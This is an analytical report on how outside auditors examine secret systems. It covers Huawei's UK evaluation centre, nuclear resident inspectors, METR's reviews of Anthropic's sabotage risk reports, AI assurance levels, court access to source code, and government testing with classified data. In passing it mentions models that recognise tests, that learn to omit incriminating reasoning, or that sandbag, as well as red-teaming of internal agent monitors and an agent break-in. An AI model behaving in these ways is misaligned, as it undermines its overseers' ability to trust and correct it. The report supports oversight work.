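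The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how the centre worked after ten years. All staff had to hold Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need, and the NCSC sponsored their clearance. Vetting typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until it was complete. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, of which 24 covered single products and five covered whole deployments in operators' networks. Operators, the centre and the NCSC set priorities together, but an NCSC technical director signed off the final programme. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

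At first, the HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions were reassuring. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board advised that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated".

The centre's staff could not show, however, that the code they reviewed was the code running in British networks. HCSEC reviewed source code, the human-readable text that engineers write. Phone companies installed binaries, the files of machine instructions that a build process produces from source code and that the equipment runs. To connect the two, an inspector has to rebuild the binary from the reviewed source and check that the result matches the installed file. The UK authorities called this binary equivalence. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for the centre to carry out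 this check at scale.

In July 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board lowered its assessment. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) quotes the board's explanation that shortcomings in Huawei's engineering had "exposed new risks". The board also found that the centre had done its technical work as required, and the centre's findings made the board less confident in the equipment.

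The board's fifth report, in March 2019, was worse. It described "further significant technical issues" and again offered only limited assurance, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post. The inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the software of one mobile base station. The copies came from four versions, and an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily have left it in the others. The authorities attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, but it is hard to see how an inspector could pick out a deliberate flaw among so many accidental ones.

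In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and said it had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could complete its planned reforms, according to Converge Digest. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that the centre's capability had improved over the period but the assurance remained limited. The seventh report, dated June 2021, described sustained progress by Huawei on particular faults and progress on binary equivalence "in line with expectations", but the work was still unfinished more than ten years after the centre opened. The board found "no overall improvement" during 2020 towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

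By then the government had already acted. In July 2020 it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was a change in U.S. sanctions that cut Huawei off from American chip technology. The NCSC judged that it could no longer expect to vouch for products that Huawei would have to redesign around other components. So two years of poor findings had not prompted the decision, though they probably made it easier to defend.

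### What carries over to model weights

Huawei's case shows that a company can let vetted outsiders examine its most valuable secrets for a decade and stay in business, and that a government can publish useful conclusions about what they find. An AI company that says nobody could ever inspect its weights safely has to explain why its position is different. It could argue that a model's weights are a single file that a thief could run immediately, while stolen base station source code is of limited use without the hardware. That risk is a reason to keep the inspection on the company's own machines, as Huawei did.

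With weights, it is easier to show that the reviewed version is the one in use. An auditor can examine the same file that the customer runs, so there is no build step between them of the kind that defeated HCSEC. The auditor computes a short fingerprint of the file, a number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight, and compares it with the fingerprint of the file on the classified network. But an operator may compress the weights to save memory, which changes the fingerprint, and the auditor cannot tell from that change whether the model's behaviour has changed too. The agency also adapted the triage model on its own intercepts, so the company's original fingerprint no longer matches, and the auditor has to fingerprint and test the adapted version.

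Showing where the weights came from is much harder. An auditor who finds no medical records in the training data may still want to prove that these data produced this model. The equivalent of HCSEC's rebuild would be to repeat the training, which costs many millions of dollars for a frontier model. Even then, the result would probably differ slightly, because large groups of chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

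The other big difference is that engineers can read source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. HCSEC's staff could find an unsafe function and tell Huawei which line to correct. The auditing games showed that experts with full access to a model's internal activity may still misjudge it. A cleared AI auditor would therefore rely more on testing and on the developer's records. In Banbury, some of the most damaging evidence was about how Huawei built its products, and an AI auditor could look for similar evidence. If a developer can't say which data went into which version of a model, the auditor has a reason for doubt even before testing it.

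The British government also distrusted the supplier and wanted to find flaws, whereas an agency that has spent years and a good part of its budget on the triage model may not want to find any. HCSEC's record is good evidence that cleared auditors can examine a company on a government's behalf, but much weaker evidence that they can examine the government that cleared them.

### Inspectors who stay on site

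HCSEC's inspectors worked away from the factory, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors inside nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They are federal employees with an office at the plant. The plant's operator must give them the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation checks, and must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. They watch control rooms, attend meetings and check a sample of maintenance work, and specialists visit for larger inspections. The NRC has limited how long resident inspectors stay at a plant, traditionally to seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Plant operators pay most of the NRC's costs through fees, but they can't choose their inspector or withhold payment after a bad report.

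Inspectors who work on site can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The hole had grown over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. NRC staff had suspected that plants of this type had cracks and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had heavily influenced that decision. The inspectors had the access they needed, but signs of a leak were not properly followed up and the agency was reluctant to act.

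A draft law, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act), would apply a similar model to AI. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Covering internal deployment matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before any customer sees it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

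The sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They announced an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the full draft text on 2 December. The bill is still a discussion draft, and the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce it in the next one. Even if it passed quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. However, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

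Nuclear inspectors can compare what they see with detailed operating limits, such as how much coolant may leak in a day. AI evaluators would have far less to compare their findings with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes another proposed federal framework because its audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. An evaluator can start work without settled methods and might help develop them, but blocking a model because of a test that nobody has agreed on would be hard to defend.

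Evaluators at the company would also miss what happens after delivery. Anthropic says its own staff can't see how the military uses Claude on classified networks, so a government evaluator working at the company couldn't either. Someone would still need access at the agency. The evaluator at the company could record a fingerprint of the weights it tested, and a cleared auditor at the agency could use it to check whether the model there started from the same file.

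### Who would do the work

Few people with clearances also understand frontier models. Even HCSEC, which needed only about 40 staff, expected trouble hiring in 2021 because demand for security specialists exceeded supply. The American citizenship rule makes the shortage worse, since many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. AI companies also pay far more than governments. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), in which Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine high-risk industries, puts a typical salary for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at $122,000, which would attract few people from a frontier lab.

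Some of the work needs patience more than rare skill. At one message a minute, the roughly 300,000 messages in the triage auditor's sample would take 5,000 hours to read, or about two and a half years for one full-time reader. A team of ten could finish in three months, but all ten would need clearances and the right languages. The agency already employs people like this, but if the auditor borrows them, they will be helping to audit their own employer. The auditor could reduce the risk of bias by hiding the model's flags from the readers and having cleared outsiders reread a random part of the sample.

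Employing recruits under escort while their vetting continues, as HCSEC did, would shorten the wait, at least for work that doesn't touch the most sensitive material. A government could also clear a standing group of auditors in advance, so that each new audit didn't begin with a year of paperwork. That would take money and people. Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that public bodies auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees, as regulators of nuclear safety and life sciences do.

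The same study contains the best-developed argument for having public bodies do the deepest evaluations themselves. Private auditors selected by the company have an incentive to be lenient so that it will select them again. Public bodies answer to the public, can get access through legal mandates and clearances, and already handle sensitive information, but they are slower and less flexible. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those with grey-box or white-box access, and that private firms under public oversight handle most black-box tests and audits of company governance.

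This is persuasive for a company's trade secrets, but the study describes how industries divide up auditing without measuring which arrangements work best. It also covers only civilian uses, where the government's own conduct is not in doubt. With the triage model, one part of the government would be checking a system that another part wants to keep. Auditors from a different department would be better than the agency's own staff, but both would answer to the same president, and under Egan the auditors would have little protection if someone decided they no longer needed access. OpenAI's cleared engineers would not provide the missing independence either.

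Even civilian AI testing can't be assumed to be independent of the White House. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. This doesn't prove that anyone has changed a test result, but the White House wants agencies to adopt AI faster, and an evaluator who reports to it may find it harder to deliver bad news.

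The Huawei centre in Banbury had more reason than most to go easy on the company it inspected. Huawei owned it, a Huawei executive sat on the board, and one of the centre's official objectives was to help Huawei's engineers improve. Yet the board's findings grew harsher over the years. Capture does not seem to have been the main problem, probably because the NCSC controlled the clearances and the programme of work, and because phone companies and ministers were waiting for the results. The harsher tone may also be partly political, since the United States was pressing its allies to drop Huawei at the time.

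Pressure did appear over which products the centre could examine. In its 2021 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose those products, and insisted that no contract should do so. Ernst & Young also noted a delay in issuing the letter of authority that let the centre operate independently. An annual check on the auditors made such problems public, although Huawei and the government had to be willing to publish them.

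The British board could write openly about bad engineering because its main subject was a commercial product. Its members unanimously agreed on the 2021 report and decided it needed no confidential annex. Publication would be harder for an intelligence agency, since parts of a report on the triage model should probably stay secret. A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but the agency makes the first decision about whether a classification does that.

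Auditors could still publish a phrase such as "limited assurance" when their findings must stay secret. From that phrase, Parliament and the phone companies learned that the experts' confidence had fallen, but an attacker could not learn where to look. Before the audit of the triage model begins, the agency and the legislative committee could agree on a short scale of such phrases and define each one, and the agency could promise to publish whichever one the auditor chooses. If they waited for the results, the agency would know which wording it wanted to prevent. The committee's cleared members would still need the full report, including the list of refused requests, because they could not tell from the phrase alone whether the auditor had found a fault or had been kept away from the logs.

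## Outside auditors bound by company confidentiality

A private auditor needs only a contract, not a security clearance, to see a company's trade secrets. The company decides whether to offer the contract, what it covers and, usually, which auditor gets it. The auditor signs a nondisclosure agreement and accepts liability for leaks, and in return sees some material that competitors and the public cannot. Anyone relying on the published result then has to interpret it without knowing most of the contract's terms.

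### What the contract grants

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these arrangements as of the end of 2025. Developers negotiated each contract separately and rarely disclosed the terms. Most evaluators got only brief black-box access, but the most generous arrangements added the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without the usual refusals, some internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company about particular facts. Companies often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could make a test unreliable for the next model.

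Companies also differ in how much they disclose about outside testing. Google DeepMind often mentions it without naming the testers, while OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers.

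Evaluators get their money from philanthropy and from fees paid by the companies they evaluate. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and has done the best-documented company reviews, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage called these donors "people who know where the bodies are buried". They may well want their employers held to account, but many people in such jobs also own shares in the company.

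Auditors also have to keep secrets from their own colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Auditors need these precautions because they can be attacked. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but developers will consider such incidents when deciding whether to let an auditor take material off site.

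### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed sabotage risk, the danger that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed in summer 2025. Anthropic treated the report as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy, and asked METR to review the argument and the redactions.

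The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR conducted the review. A small METR team received the full and redacted reports on 20 August. It then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of facts that METR's analysis would depend on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant skill. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had done only one interview when it published the review, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

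One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. The company had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. That reasoning helps people monitor the model, but training that rewards or punishes it can teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. METR had no power to compel Anthropic to do anything, but its request for details led the company to look again, find that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report.

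METR could not publish the checklist answers or directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each new model. It did confirm that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred in the public report, and that the reasons given were fair. Readers can't check redacted passages themselves, so this is one of the more useful things an auditor under a nondisclosure agreement can tell them.

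The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6 and examines five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted all five, but found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have released part of another passage with little downside. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It objected that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests, and that the main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a small staff survey.

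According to the same appendix, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before release, mainly to remove sensitive information, and METR could say whether anything had been removed. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also had "the general ability to veto the publication of METR's review", but it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR says it wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

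Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR published a review of each version. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review, which covers the original report. The revision resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. In 2025 METR published only its final review and noted in a footnote that an earlier draft contained six significant issues instead of three. Publishing both reviews is better because readers can see what the company got wrong before it received METR's feedback.

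METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its entry-level researchers, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so even a unanimous result was compatible with a 49% chance. Five respondents initially gave answers that implied a greater risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

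METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this" and relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the months Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without automating a field of research. Anthropic had the same veto as before but made no redactions. The lack of redactions counts in favour of the arrangement, as does the miscounted answer, which no reader of the public report could have spotted.

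All three reviews came out after the models were on sale, so they could inform customers and improve the next report but couldn't have delayed a release. METR also wrote in March that it would have been less confident without the weeks of uneventful public use, evidence that an auditor reporting before release won't have.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of these reviews need to know roughly how much an audit of this depth can reveal. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The costs are their own rough estimates.

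| Level | Access and time | What a reader may conclude | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months with one system, mostly through queries, plus a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Skills that need expert prompting to bring out, undisclosed systems, practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
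| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company | The company ran the tests it described and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has hidden no major training run or serious safety gap | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
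| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The claim is true even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods and cryptographic weaknesses that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

The most important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results but probably not determined fraud. AAL-4 borrows its standard from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as achievable and said AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but said both might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

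They recommend that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They also want accreditation for auditors, legal protection for those who work in good faith, and audit requirements in government purchasing, especially for health and defence. They propose a new body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American financial auditors.

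Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. A company might offer a well-behaved public chatbot while using a stronger model internally, with fewer restrictions and wider permissions. Relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool can also make a finding out of date, so they want each audit to list the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them changes.

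The levels are a sensible vocabulary, but they rest on judgement more than on measured detection rates. Auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest could read the models' internal activity and still misjudged most of them, so more access doesn't guarantee the confidence that the higher levels are meant to provide. Many of the people who wrote the proposal also work for organisations that would get more business if companies followed its advice, including METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company. This is a reason to have someone else check the proposal's cost and benefit figures, but not a reason to reject it.

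An AAL-1 audit of the company's general-purpose model would reveal nothing about the triage model's miss rate, because the agency adapted the model afterwards on intercepts the auditor can't see. AAL-2 requires the auditor to confirm that the model examined is the model in use, which even the company can't do on an air-gapped network. In a private audit, the auditor could still find out whether the company had seen worse results in its own tests than it told the agency.

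### Audits since January 2026

METR was once reluctant to be called an auditor, and said in an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything". Brundage and colleagues still count its 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. In its reviews of March and May 2026, METR grades individual claims but doesn't state an assurance level. These reviews seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, since METR read an unredacted safety argument and details of internal surveys but mostly had to accept Anthropic's account of them.

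METR went on to review two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, publishing one review on 20 October and the other on 5 November. It has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October.

Two other projects went further than reviewing documents. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They are probably the closest published work has come to the AAL-2 idea of testing a company's practices directly, because the testers didn't have to take the company's word that its monitors worked.

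METR also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. AVERI is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", Brundage said in *The Launch of AVERI*, but it planned some pilot audits and has since tried a double-blind test.

Staff and access seem to limit auditing more than money does. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for more than 100 AAL-1 audits at the estimated prices. Brundage and colleagues put the whole field at a few hundred full-time staff, including those in government institutes. Access is the scarcest of the three because each developer can refuse it.

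### What the law compels

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can no longer refuse all outside evaluators, because the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API, the interface through which software sends queries to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act doesn't mention model weights here, though that wording could plausibly include them. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is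 higher.

Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once it is no longer needed. The experts would therefore be bound by secrecy much as METR is, but the developer neither chooses them nor can veto their findings. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so it's too early to say how deeply the Commission will examine models. These powers don't cover an AI system used exclusively for national security. If the company behind the triage model also sells its general-purpose model in Europe, however, the Commission could examine that one.

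The Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories with the riskiest models to commission independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Some people read the Act and the code together as implying a need for independent auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January.

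American law requires much less outside auditing. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require an outside audit either.

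Since January 2026, California's privacy rules have required yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses that handle personal data on a large scale, which should include the bigger AI companies. The first audits are due in April 2028. The auditor can be an employee, and the company sends the state only a certificate that it completed the audit. The audits cover the protection of personal information, so a company could pass even if its model were dangerous in other ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title, is still a bill.

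### Source code in court

Courts have long dealt with secret software in disputes over evidence. A judge can order the owner to show its source code to the other side's expert under a protective order, which forbids the expert to disclose the code or use it for anything outside the case. The other side, not the owner, chooses this expert, who is paid to look for faults.

New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool is the best example of what such an expert can find. The city's medical examiner developed the program to calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a suspect, and used it in more than a thousand cases from 2011. The examiner's laboratory resisted requests for the code. In 2016, in the federal gun case *United States v. Johnson*, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to let the defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine the code under a protective order.

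Adams found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data. A DNA test compares samples at several locations on the genome. At each location, the function added up how common the observed genetic variants were in the population, and if the total reached 97%, the program dropped that location from the calculation. This could change the result for or against a suspect, and analysts running the program had no indication that it had happened. Neither the published description of the method nor the validation studies mentioned the function. The laboratory maintained that the function had little effect, but it had been presenting results in court from a program that differed from the one it had described.

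The protective order also kept Adams's discovery from other people convicted with evidence from the same software. Adams couldn't discuss the details publicly until October 2017, when Caproni lifted the order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. By then the laboratory had stopped using the tool for new cases. A protective order or nondisclosure agreement that lets one expert find a fault may also prevent everyone else affected from learning about it.

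In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered what access was adequate. Prosecutors had used TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program, to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Its owner, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence's expert inspect the code on terms that allowed only handwritten notes and imposed a $1 million penalty for mishandling it. The company estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through the program's roughly 170,000 lines. Cybergenetics meant this to show that inspection was pointless, but it's also a good argument against limiting experts to handwritten notes.

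The court ordered access to the code and related documents under a suitable protective order. It told judges in such cases to consider whether the request had a rational basis, how specific it was, and how to protect the owner's property. It cited the Forensic Statistical Tool as one example of why validation studies might not be enough. Other courts have disagreed, including New York's highest court, which in 2022 upheld a conviction that relied on TrueAllele although the defence had never seen the source code.

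Reading code could reveal faults in the ordinary software around a language model, but not why the model itself missed a document. For example, the triage system might have a rule that discards very short messages before the model sees them. A test using longer messages would never reveal that rule, but an expert with the code might find it in an afternoon.

### Who chooses, who pays and who edits

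In court the judge sets the terms, but in a voluntary audit the company chooses and often pays the auditor, and can edit or block the result. Sceptics may therefore reasonably doubt a favourable result. The usual warning comes from financial auditing, where Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen failed to stop one of the largest frauds in American history.

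METR's record is a partial answer to this objection. METR takes no fees and has published criticism that must have embarrassed Anthropic. But it depends on developers for access and free model use, and its research would suffer if they withdrew these. It has also agreed with the company's main conclusion in each of the three reviews described above. The real test of the veto would be a review that found a model on sale to be dangerous, and no such review is public.

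Changing the publication terms would be the easiest remedy. A contract could let the company remove only defined kinds of secret, by a fixed deadline, and let the auditor state how much was removed and whether the missing material affected the conclusion. METR already does some of this. Standard terms across the industry would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who asks for less. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and AVERI, has made a start with a standard called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues add that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

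Rules about auditors' finances are harder to apply in such a small field. Other professions often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. A firm that audits only frontier developers has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, so at least one would almost certainly provide more than that. Long waiting periods before people can move between developers and auditors would also exclude many who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, while letting recent employees do narrow technical work under them.

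Someone other than the company could pay for the audit. Insurers lose money when an auditor is too lenient, so they have a reason to want accurate results. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for investigating a catastrophe far larger than that, and some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. Other options include an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on this by the end of 2026 but didn't recommend a particular funding model, because there was so little evidence about which ones work.

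The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central pool, and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much each one mattered. Smoke is also much easier to measure a second time than a model's hidden intentions. Still, auditors from the same profession became far more honest when the factories could no longer choose or pay them. AI developers could set up a similar pool voluntarily, but a company that expected a bad result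 could leave it, so making developers accept auditors they hadn't picked would probably require a law.

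## Government testing with classified or sealed data

Government laboratories already audit AI models, and developers don't choose these auditors. The laboratories can test a model with material that private firms aren't allowed to hold, such as nuclear weapons data or millions of visa photographs. The developer gives the laboratory the model or remote access to it, and the laboratory runs the test out of the developer's sight. It then releases only part of what it learned. It may publish a table of error rates, warn the developer privately, or only attach a label.

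The test material stays sealed only if the laboratory runs the model on machines that the developer can't monitor. Anyone who relies on the results also has to trust the laboratory about everything it withholds.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the U.S. Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, knows which facts would help someone build one. Most of Anthropic's staff can't legally see those facts, so if Claude gave an alarming answer about bomb design, they might not be able to tell whether it was correct.

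NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After about a year of this, the two sides started work on a classifier that would spot dangerous nuclear conversations. Anthropic describes the process, which had four steps:

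1. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that separate questions about weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the cycle.

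An Anthropic spokesperson said the company used more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations to protect users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

| Secret | Holder | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of nuclear weapons | NNSA | The risk indicators and some example prompts |
| Claude | Anthropic | A working model in the top secret environment |
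| Users' conversations | Anthropic | Artificial prompts in their place |

Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts and 81 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

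The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, but by the same arithmetic as for the triage model, this rules out only a false alarm rate above about 3.6%. Suppose one nuclear conversation in a thousand is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. Among 100,000 such conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 attempts. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, a rate this test couldn't rule out, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

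The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but has given no error rate for that traffic.

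Anthropic and the NNSA built a working safeguard without Anthropic seeing the classified material or the NNSA seeing users' messages. That is a real achievement, but it is less impressive as an audit, because the NNSA was checking a tool it had helped design, using prompts modelled on its own examples. A danger missing from its list could easily be missing from the test too. The published figures describe the classifier, not Claude, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the NNSA's red-teaming, so outsiders can't tell how much Claude could have helped a weapons builder.

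The agency that owns the triage model could copy this arrangement by giving the company's uncleared engineers an unclassified description of what makes a document a priority. The company could then invent messages and use them to find faults. But the miss rate on invented messages, like the one on news reports, might be much lower than the miss rate on real intercepts.

### Face recognition at NIST

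The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory in the U.S. Commerce Department, has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. Developers send it compiled software, which NIST can't easily read. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. This comes close to a double-blind evaluation, and competing companies from many countries have accepted it for years.

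In December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published the best-known result, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings. Government records gave each person's sex, age, and race or country of birth.

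A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). Grother and colleagues kept each algorithm's threshold fixed and compared its error rates across groups.

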